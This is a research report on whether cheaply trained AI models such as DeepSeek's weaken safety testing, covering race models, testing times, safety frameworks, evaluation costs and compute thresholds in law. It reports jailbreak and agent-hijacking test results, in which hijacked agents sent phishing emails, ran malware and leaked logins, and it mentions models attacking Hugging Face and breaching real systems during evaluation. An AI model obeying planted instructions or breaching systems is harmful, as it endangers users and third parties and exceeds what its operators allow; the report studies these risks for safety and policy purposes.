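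The same model also provides the best theoretical reason to doubt the argument. If compute becomes cheap enough for one developer but not for its competitors, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100 per cent, because the others can no longer compete and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. Large developers also benefit from efficiency, and those that design their own chips or keep their best methods secret could widen their lead this way. However, a small advantage can reduce safety before a larger one improves it. Efficiency gains that reach followers first, as with distillation, reduce the lead.

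*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the speed of research but not safety testing. In the model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule limiting each lab's research compute would stretch this to 69 months. The labs hurry mostly because each wants the commercial prize for arriving first, and adding labs makes each one hurry more. Gan took several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit group, assumed others, and calls the result illustrative.

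In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. Real open-weight releases are late and incomplete. A free model that matches the leading models of a few months earlier could make being first less worthwhile, or it could make a leader more eager to profit before the free model arrives.

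None of these models has a separate stage for testing before release. In the race models, safety either slows a developer down or uses compute that could have improved performance, and the contest ends with one winner. Real companies release many AI systems, and a company whose system causes harm can lose customers to a more careful one. The models describe how competition could reduce care, but estimating the size of the effect requires evidence about actual companies.

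### Which rivals the leaders respond to

On 28 January 2025, the day after the stock market fall, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called R1 impressive for its price and said OpenAI would release some products sooner ("we will pull up some releases"), according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025). But he added that OpenAI was mostly excited to carry on with its research plans. He didn't say which releases he meant, or whether OpenAI would shorten testing to bring them forward.

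In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut its testing from months to days. Her sources, eight people familiar with OpenAI's tests, blamed competitive pressure. Her article, which Goldbach (2025) reproduced in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, names the competitors as Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, as does City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

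Criddle's article doesn't mention DeepSeek, but retellings of it do. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) says OpenAI wanted to keep its edge, particularly against open-weight models from companies like DeepSeek.

The pressure therefore came more from rivals with large budgets than from low-cost ones, at least according to the people who felt it. Even competition from free models didn't have to come from a low-cost developer, since Meta also published its models' weights. The complaints also predate R1. Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, left in 2024 after disagreeing with its leaders over safety, according to Windows Central.

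A cheap rival could still add to the pressure indirectly. Once a free model matches a company's older products, the company can't charge much for them and needs newer ones to sell. People inside the company might describe this as competition with Google, because the new model has to beat Google's. Criddle's report doesn't show that this happened, but her sources could easily have missed it.

### The record of testing times

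The length of safety testing is public for only a few models, and several of those figures come from journalists' unnamed sources. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) reported that OpenAI hired about 50 academics and experts to attack GPT-4 over six months. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got the model to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. The Decoder reported that OpenAI compressed the safety testing of GPT-4o into one week. Some testers of the reasoning model o3 had less than a week, according to Criddle.

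OpenAI's announcements give a rough figure for a more recent model, Astra. The company decided on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It confirmed this 25 days later, on 1 September, after further evaluations (*Path to Astra*).

| Model | Year of release | Testing time | What the time covers |
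|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 6 months | Attacks by outside experts |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 1 week | Safety testing before release |
| o3 | 2025 | Less than a week | Access for some testers |
| Astra | 2026 | At least 25 days | OpenAI's further cyber evaluations |

The testing times cover different work, so the table can't establish a trend. But the large drop came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and OpenAI released GPT-4o months before DeepSeek's V3 and R1. OpenAI's o3, which came after R1, was tested for about as short a time as GPT-4o. These figures don't show that DeepSeek's arrival made OpenAI cut its testing further.

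A short testing window may also be unrelated to competition, since a company has less reason to test for months if it believes its models can't yet pose severe risks. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI's managers might think people exaggerate the dangers of current models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) stated that even the company's most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

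Cheaper training could also shorten testing without any rival, by letting a developer release models more often. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it could release better models more often because advances in reasoning unlocked new abilities "without as much training". In its announcement of the framework, it added that some improvements needed no major new training run. A team that tests one model at a time can spend six months on each if there are two releases a year, but only one month if there are twelve. The last stage of training R1 took about 80 hours. Six months of testing would have taken 54 times as long, and the developer could have trained several better versions in that time.

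OpenAI's rules ordinarily require no additional safety measures for a model that it distils or fine-tunes from one below the "High" capability level, unless there is reason to think that the model's abilities have increased significantly. This is sensible for a minor update. But a cheap round of reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability, and someone has to notice the increase before the additional measures apply.

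### Competitor clauses

Safety frameworks also let companies openly take their competitors into account. Under its framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in a given area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

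The clause concerns safeguards and doesn't mention testing time, so it is only indirect evidence for the argument about testing. It is more relevant to cheap open-weight models than to most full-cost rivals, because users can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights. The clause's conditions restrain OpenAI less when a competitor's safeguards are weaker. If an open-weight model reached the High level for biological weapons, anyone could get such help from it, so OpenAI could argue that relaxing its own filters would add little risk. OpenAI could also easily remain more protective than a model with no working safeguards.

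OpenAI said in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to serious risks. In its posts from August to November, OpenAI described stricter safeguards and did not cite a less careful competitor as a reason for changing them.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which brought its rules closer to the race models. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's example with public information, the leader's safety also depends on its lead. A low-cost competitor that eliminated Anthropic's lead would therefore affect whether the company pauses, but so would OpenAI or Google if they caught up, and they can spend far more on doing so.

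Many AI companies' safety frameworks leave them room to relax their precautions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

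A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much the wording of a safety framework can matter. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company's framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one had not shown it could. The framework requires such safeguards when a model with High cyber capability is used at large scale inside the company, and it sets no condition there about independent work. But the accompanying description of the risk refers to models that combine the two abilities. The framework also lists long independent work as a separate research category, where it calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model has High or Critical capability in any tracked area.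 Both readings are possible, and OpenAI chose the less demanding one.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026, even though several low-cost developers were close behind, so competition doesn't always force leaders to hurry.

In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI immediately stopped some of its research. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it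 also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Anthropic delayed pre-training new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company said the decision was independent of any safety incident.

These delays were substantial compared with the leaders' advantage. Six weeks is about a third of the four months by which open-weight models trail on average, and two-thirds of the 64 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the frontier at release. Starting pre-training later doesn't have to delay the finished model by the same amount, but Anthropic was clearly willing to risk part of its lead.

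OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence about ordinary releases. They followed a serious accident and signs that Astra had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI's framework calls for a halt. A company may stop after an accident and still rush its routine tests. Both companies also mainly delayed training, which doesn't necessarily allow more time to test a finished model. OpenAI's September pause also stopped some evaluations.

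OpenAI also has a reason to stress the disadvantages of caution. In a proposal published around 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for common standards so that companies that take more precautions don't lose out to those that take fewer. According to InfoCom, they cited the September pause as a choice they had made without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. This suggests that they feel competitive pressure, although it didn't stop them from pausing.

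Gan's model supports the view that a lab acting alone can reduce risk only to a limited extent. Halving its research compute delays a lab by only about four months, because its stock of chips keeps growing, and its rivals only partly match the slowdown. Most of the reduction in risk requires a rule that binds everyone. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six leading American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but does not limit the speed of development.

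Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that American labs may avoid agreements with each other because they fear antitrust action. A joint promise to pause could look like an agreement to restrict output.

Low-cost followers would matter much more to a joint slowdown than to any single company's testing schedule. Gan's common rule adds 51 months to the race. Any developer less than 51 months behind could overtake the labs that obeyed the rule, and by every published estimate the best Chinese models are much less than 51 months behind. American companies could safely agree among themselves to a delay of a few months, but a longer one would have to include DeepSeek, Moonshot and similar developers.

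### What testers miss when they have less time

One person who had tested GPT-4 told Criddle that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. With a week to test, they would probably have missed them. A simple model gives a sense of scale. If testers are equally likely to find a certain danger on any day, and would need 60 days on average, then

chance of finding it in t days = 1 − e^(−t ÷ 60)

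where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. They have an 11 per cent chance in a week and a 95 per cent chance in six months. If automated tools let them search ten times as fast, the chance in a week rises to 69 per cent. Real dangers vary a great deal in how hard they are to find, so the 60 days are only an illustration.

OpenAI attributed the shorter times to automation and told the Financial Times that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Its framework divides tests into "scalable evaluations", which run automatically, and "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. OpenAI runs the automated tests on every covered model. If a model's scores stay below a preset threshold, OpenAI's safety advisers can decide against further testing.

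Skipping slower tests when automated ones find no danger saves weeks if the automated tests are reliable. But if they miss a danger, the slower test that might have caught it may never happen. The framework treats the results of any single round of testing as a minimum estimate of a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

Criddle's sources also described other shortcuts. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune versions of its models for dangerous tasks, to see how much help a determined user could get, but it had done this only in a limited way and with an older, weaker model. It also ran some tests on versions it updated again before release. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed method for the fine-tuning tests, and that the versions it tested were "basically identical" to the released ones. More testing time would help with both problems, but so would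 more staff or a rule against late changes.

Meanwhile, good tests are taking longer to build. "The Last Ones", the simulated attack that UK AISI used, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Having three experts attempt each of 50 such tasks to measure their difficulty would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half for one person. Testers can do this before the new model exists. But if the model solves nearly all 50 tasks, they can't tell how much more it can do, and they have to write harder ones during the testing window.

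Tests also take longer to run. The models in the Hugging Face incident reportedly worked on their own for days, so a test of that ability must also last for days. Running many copies at once gives more attempts, but a one-week window leaves no time to repeat a five-day test that turns out to be faulty. Tests of cyber abilities need secure environments because, according to Axios, Anthropic also found evidence that its models had breached real systems during their evaluation. In August, OpenAI said many of Astra's workloads would remain paused until it had moved them to more secure systems.

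The developer of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 has to finish safety testing before publishing the weights, because it can't correct copies that people have already downloaded.

One response is to test earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. A developer that works this way may have tested a model for months even if the final testing period is short, but outside evaluators who see only the finished model still depend on that period.

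## Whether cheaply trained models are less safe

A developer with enough time to test a model may lack the money or prefer to spend it on something else. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, the networking company Cisco reported that the model had failed to block any of Cisco's attacks, and suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Testers can check whether cheap models have weaker safeguards by giving the same harmful requests to cheap and expensive models. Showing that a small budget causes weaker safeguards is much harder, because most of the cheap models are also open-weight and Chinese.

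### Tests of DeepSeek's early models

Cisco ran an automatic attack with 50 random prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. SecurityWeek reported that the attack worked on R1 every time, on OpenAI's o1 26 per cent of the time, and on the other models 36 to 96 per cent of the time. Fifty prompts are too few to distinguish R1 from the worst of the others, which blocked two of them, because a model that blocks none of 50 could still have a true failure rate of 94 per cent. HarmBench also includes requests for copyrighted text, on which R1 did especially badly. *DeepSeek-R1* describes one failure in which R1 wrote out the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song, which poses little security risk.

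In a broader comparison in September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). Its testers combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. R1-0528, an update of R1 and the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models, according to NIST.

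CAISI also tested for agent hijacking, in which someone plants malicious instructions in emails, websites or other data that an AI agent reads while working for its user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

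Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights. CAISI's results therefore apply to people who host the models themselves, but not necessarily to DeepSeek's own service, where a filter flags risky conversations and V3 is then used to determine whether to withdraw the answer.

DeepSeek measured the effect of this filter in a safety report that accompanied the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 subjects, from discrimination to drug trafficking, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. A version of GPT-4o classed each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek says these labels matched human ones in more than 95 per cent of the cases it checked.

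| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| V3 without filter | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% |
| R1 without filter | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |

Without the filter, R1 was the least safe model in the table. The filter cut its unsafe answers by two-thirds, to fewer than any of the American models gave, but made refusals almost five times as common. DeepSeek wrote the questions, and many concern everyday matters such as bullying or family ethics, so the results are weak evidence of whether R1 would help with a serious attack.

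R1 was also less safe than V3, the model DeepSeek built it from. Without the filter, the share of unsafe answers to questions about harming people rose from 17.5 per cent for V3 to 32.5 per cent for R1, but the share for questions about discrimination hardly changed. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study by outside researchers, found a similar decline in safety and suggested that training a model to reason may weaken its safeguards. It also attributed the decline to R1's lack of extensive safety training.

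### Newer Chinese models

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better in some respects. In July 2026, CAISI gave it 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, and it refused most of them even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood them for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American models.

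GLM-5.2's safeguards were much weaker when a request didn't look malicious. On ten tasks that involved building working exploits, it never refused, although each task could run to 300 messages. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other models, which included DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. This comparison is some of the best available evidence on V4's safeguards, because CAISI measured only capability and cost in its report on V4-Pro. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 had the same weakness on exploits as GLM-5.2 when UK AISI and CAISI tested it.

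CAISI tested the American models with all the filters their customers encounter and the Chinese models without any added filters, as they would run if someone hosted them privately. R1's threefold improvement with a filter suggests how much this difference can matter. The tests therefore give good evidence that downloaded Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American services, but much less evidence about how the companies' own services compare.

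### What safety testing costs

The best argument that low budgets cause weak safeguards is that testing doesn't get cheaper when training does. Finding out whether a model can help a novice make a virus takes the same experts and the same laboratory whether the model cost $6 million or $500 million to train. The testing therefore takes a larger share of the smaller budget:

share = cost of testing ÷ cost of training

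Running automated tests is cheap. Artificial Analysis put the cost of running its main index on Kimi K2.5 at $371. The index measures capability, but a safety benchmark of similar length should cost about the same to run. CAISI's test of hacking skill has 285 tasks and allows up to a million tokens for each, with input tokens counting for less than output tokens. If V4-Pro used the full allowance for output, one run would cost about $990 at list price.

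Paying people costs far more. The example below assumes ten automated benchmarks, a red team as large as GPT-4's, and 50 long tasks that human experts try first so that their difficulty is known. It also assumes an hourly rate of $100, and 40 hours of work for each red-teamer.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | 10 × $1,000 | $10,000 |
| New long tasks | 3,000 hours × $100 | $300,000 |
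| Expert red team | 50 people × 40 hours × $100 | $200,000 |
| Total | | $510,000 |

The total cost of this testing is 8.5 per cent of the cost of a $6 million training run but only 0.1 per cent of a $500 million one. The proportion is even higher for a cheap update. R1's own training stages cost $294,000, so this testing would have cost 1.7 times as much as the training.

Those percentages overstate the burden on a company like DeepSeek, because the final training run is a small part of what it spends. If V3 and R1 together took $26 million to $61 million of R&D compute, an estimate based on other companies' accounts, the same tests would add about 1 to 2 per cent to that amount. DeepSeek raised about $22 billion in 2026, so it can afford the tests now. The argument applies better to a small team that fine-tunes another developer's model and has almost no other expenses.

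The cost of testing isn't completely fixed either. A model that is cheap to use is also cheap to test automatically. Artificial Analysis's figures imply that running its index cost more than $1,480 for Claude Opus 4.5 but less than $75 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A follower also has a good idea of which dangers to look for, because the leader's model had similar abilities months earlier, and it can reuse published tests such as HarmBench and ExploitBench. This saves much of the $300,000 for new tasks. But developers can train a model to do well on public tests, so a follower that relies on them may overestimate its model's safety.

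Some safeguards are cheap too. DeepSeek trained R1's safety scoring model on 106,000 examples. If each was 1,000 tokens long, one training pass would take 19 GPU-hours at V3's rate and cost $38. Even if people checked every example at $2 each, that would cost $212,000. DeepSeek's filter needed no new model because V3 did the reviewing. The cost of monitoring accounts for misuse depends on the number of users and has little to do with the cost of training.

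### Budgets and priorities

OpenAI's gpt-oss helps test the budget explanation because it is an open-weight model that a rich company trained cheaply. Training the larger version took about as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3.2. If CAISI's 8 per cent is an average over the four American models, gpt-oss responded to at most 32 per cent of the malicious requests, even if the other three refused them all. R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent. An open-weight model with a small training run therefore doesn't have to comply with malicious requests as often as R1-0528 did. However, OpenAI could reuse safety data and staff it had already paid for, so gpt-oss doesn't show that a poor company could have done as well.

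The age of the models explains little of the gap in CAISI's 2025 tests. R1-0528 was only a few months older than GPT-5, and DeepSeek's newer V3.1 was no more secure. Defences do improve with time, but an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers had become only slightly less successful at slipping malicious instructions past models. With ten tries, they still succeeded about half the time.

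A developer's nationality matters mostly because of what its government requires. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 model from Moonshot, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models. Both companies evidently had the resources to shape their models' answers on subjects their government cared about, which suggests that their weak safeguards in other areas partly reflected their priorities. Still, it is easier to shape a model's answers to ordinary political questions than to make it resist a user determined to get around its refusals.

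Large budgets don't guarantee strong safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that safeguards varied widely among the flagship models of four companies with large budgets. In DeepSeek's test, GPT-4o gave more unsafe answers than V3 did without its filter, even though GPT-4o's result included any filters OpenAI used. DeepSeek had an interest in that result and chose a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, but the comparison is still evidence against a simple link between money and safety.

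### Safety frameworks and grades

The quality of companies' published safety frameworks isn't closely related to their budgets either. Stelling and colleagues compared twelve frameworks, and Cohere, a Canadian developer with far less money than the leaders, came last with 8 per cent, far behind Anthropic. But Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, scored the same as Cohere, 25 per cent, on whether it had a senior executive in charge of risk. The median company scored zero on that criterion.

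A company that adopted the best commitment among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent. A company can copy a rival's published commitment at almost no cost, although keeping it can be expensive. Stelling and colleagues also warn that a company's actions may not match its written commitments.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes more of the low-cost developers. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of experts grade nine companies in six areas, on a scale from 4 (an A) to 0 (an F). The table compares the results from July 2026 with those from July 2025. The 2026 results are as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), and the 2025 results are from the institute's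 *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Developer | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | Above F, fourth place |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | Above F, fifth or sixth place |
| Alibaba | Not graded | Above F, fifth or sixth place |
| xAI | D (1.23) | F, seventh place |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F |
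| Mistral | Not graded | F |

The top four companies all have large budgets, but below them the ranking has little to do with money. Z.ai reported spending only $216 million on R&D compute in a year, yet it ranked above xAI, which had used a huge amount of compute on a single model, Grok 3. Z.ai also ranked above DeepSeek, although both are Chinese companies that publish the weights of relatively cheap models. According to Axios, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

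The grades also cover governance and openness about safety, so they aren't a direct measure of how well a model refuses harmful requests. eWeek warned readers not to treat them as certifications of individual models. The institute relies on public information and what companies choose to provide, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. A small developer that tests carefully but publishes little could therefore get a poor grade, while a large one can more easily afford staff to write reports and answer questionnaires.

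A lack of money probably affects safety most when a team can't pay for any experts. For the companies behind the best-known cheap models, the evidence suggests that safety depends more on their priorities and their decision to publish weights without a filter.

### What outside researchers gain

Cheap open-weight models also let outsiders do some safety research they couldn't otherwise afford. Researchers can download a model, examine how it works internally and repeat one another's experiments. Bengio and colleagues report that companies with closed models often adopt techniques that others developed on open ones. Lewis Tunstall, who refereed the R1 paper, told Scientific American that it is very hard to judge whether a system poses risks if its developers share little about how they made it. The referees' comments led DeepSeek to add details about R1's safety.

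Outsiders began testing R1 within weeks of its release. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested R1 and V3 against categories from a Chinese government safety standard. Its researchers believed it was the first safety evaluation of R1 in Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on R1 and on small models from Google and Meta. A developer that checked only which requests R1 refused would have missed this danger to other companies' models.

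Low prices let researchers run more of these tests. With $5,000, a researcher could run Artificial Analysis's index at most three times on Claude Opus 4.5, but 13 times on Kimi K2.5 and at least 67 times on DeepSeek-V3.2. Repeating a test matters because a model may answer the same question differently each time.

Cheap access to a model doesn't guarantee a well-designed experiment. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's service with K3 on another company's servers, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and V4-Pro as controls. Reasoning and Moonshot's filter were both on in the first setup and both off in the second, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Testing K3 on the other company's servers with reasoning on and no filter would help separate them, and the researcher wouldn't need Moonshot's permission.

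Cheap training lets outsiders change how a model learns and measure the effect on its safety. The last stage of training R1 cost $82,000, so an outside team could run a similar stage twice, with and without a reward for safe answers, for about $164,000 in computing. This would help establish whether training a model to reason weakens its safeguards or whether DeepSeek did too little safety training. The team would need its own training examples, because DeepSeek hasn't published the data it used.

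Researchers could also test safeguards that developers must build in from the start. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful topics from the pre-training data can protect an open-weight model more robustly than other methods. A direct test requires pre-training one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. The two runs would cost about $10.7 million at V3's full scale, but around $320,000 at 10²³ FLOP each. Researchers would still have to repeat the test at a larger scale, because a small model may know too little about a dangerous subject for the filter to make a difference.

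## Rules that identify dangerous models by compute or cost

Most AI models are harmless, so lawmakers who want to require safety testing need a way to identify the few that may be dangerous. Developers need to know before training which rules will apply, so lawmakers can't rely only on test results. Developers know in advance roughly how much computation they will use, and the most capable models have generally used the most. The European Union, California and New York therefore use training compute as a stand-in for danger, and some earlier bills also used the cost of that compute.

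The European Commission explains in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it prefers compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission also admits that compute is an imperfect measure of capability. As training becomes more efficient, it gets harder to judge what a model can do from the amount of compute used to train it.

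### How efficiency erodes a threshold

Suppose a law applies to models above T operations, and algorithms improve by a factor of g each year. After t years, a model just below the line performs as well as one that would have needed

T × gᵗ

operations when the law began. The EU's AI Act, which has a line at 10²⁵ FLOP, entered into force in August 2024. By August 2026, a model just below that line would have matched a 2024 model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP if progress was threefold a year, or 3.6 × 10²⁶ if it was sixfold. To keep catching the same level of performance, the EU would have had to lower the line to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ or 2.8 × 10²³.

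Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the purpose of the law. A model that can help a novice make a virus is just as dangerous after better models appear, so a threshold meant to catch that ability has to fall as training such a model takes less compute. If the law is meant to single out the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as leading developers use more compute. The EU's law leans towards the second purpose, since it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission says this level is not fixed.

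California's lawmakers wanted their rules to keep up with the most advanced AI models without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. However, in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature acknowledges that these companies' models may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future, which may require another law.

### The legal thresholds

| Rule | Models covered | Company test | Status |
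|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or chosen by the Commission | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million for the fullest duties | Enacted in 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 bill | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Replaced in 2026 |
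| New York RAISE Act, final law | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million for the fullest duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or fine-tuned from such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million | None | Vetoed in 2024 |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more compute than its threshold poses "systemic risk". The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than expected for its compute, but the Commission won't exempt a model because it has good safeguards. Open-weight developers with suitable licences also lose their exemption from some documentation duties if their models enter the systemic-risk category.

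The Commission's non-binding guidelines generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities before release. Besides pre-training and fine-tuning, this includes generating training data that isn't public. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. It doesn't have to count failed experiments, safety tests, or training reward models and the teacher models used in distillation. Operations in every number format count equally, so DeepSeek's eight-bit arithmetic doesn't reduce its total.

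California counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning toward its threshold. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold must publish basic information about the model. Those with revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

### Cost and distillation clauses

A cost test can protect researchers who use a lot of cheap computation, but falling prices weaken it. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have covered only models that exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in cost. At V3's cost per operation, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $160 million. If hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper each year, that cost would fall below $100 million after 17 months, and a model could then exceed the compute threshold without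 being covered. According to Inside Global Tech, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but not the dollar threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

The first version of New York's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) used similar numbers. It defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run at average US cloud prices, the same narrow measure as V3's $5.576 million. If the final run's share of R&D compute matched the estimates for MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI, a company whose final run cost $100 million would have spent roughly $440 million to $1 billion on total R&D compute.

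The bill also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the new model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. But its duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that made only distilled models at the price of DeepSeek's V3, slightly over $5 million each, would have needed 18 of them to pass that total. The clause would therefore have applied mainly to smaller versions of models from companies that the bill already covered.

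It also defined distillation narrowly, as supervised learning that uses a larger model to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. A developer that used Claude only to grade answers during reinforcement learning could have argued that this wasn't supervised learning.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She had objected that its broad duties were not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that removed the cost threshold and the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) instead uses California's compute and revenue thresholds.

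The revenue test favours developers that spend heavily before they earn much. DeepSeek had revenue of about $70 million in the first seven months of 2026, so it could train a model above 10²⁶ operations and still avoid the fullest duties. However, both states also count the revenue of affiliated companies, which could include the hedge fund High-Flyer.

### DeepSeek V4-Pro and the European line

V3 needed only a third of the compute at which the EU's presumption begins. V4-Pro's pre-training on 33 trillion tokens took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 3 per cent below that threshold before any post-training is counted. Several things could make up the remaining gap of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

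| Possible addition | Amount needed to fill the gap |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | About 50 times the compute of R1-Zero's training |
| Non-public training data written by V3 | 4 trillion tokens, including those discarded |
| Later updates to the model | A third of the compute apparently added between V3 and V3.2 |

If DeepSeek kept one in ten of the tokens it generated, 4 trillion generated tokens would leave 400 billion for training, or 1.2 per cent of V4-Pro's data. DeepSeek wouldn't have to count the generated tokens if it had made them public.

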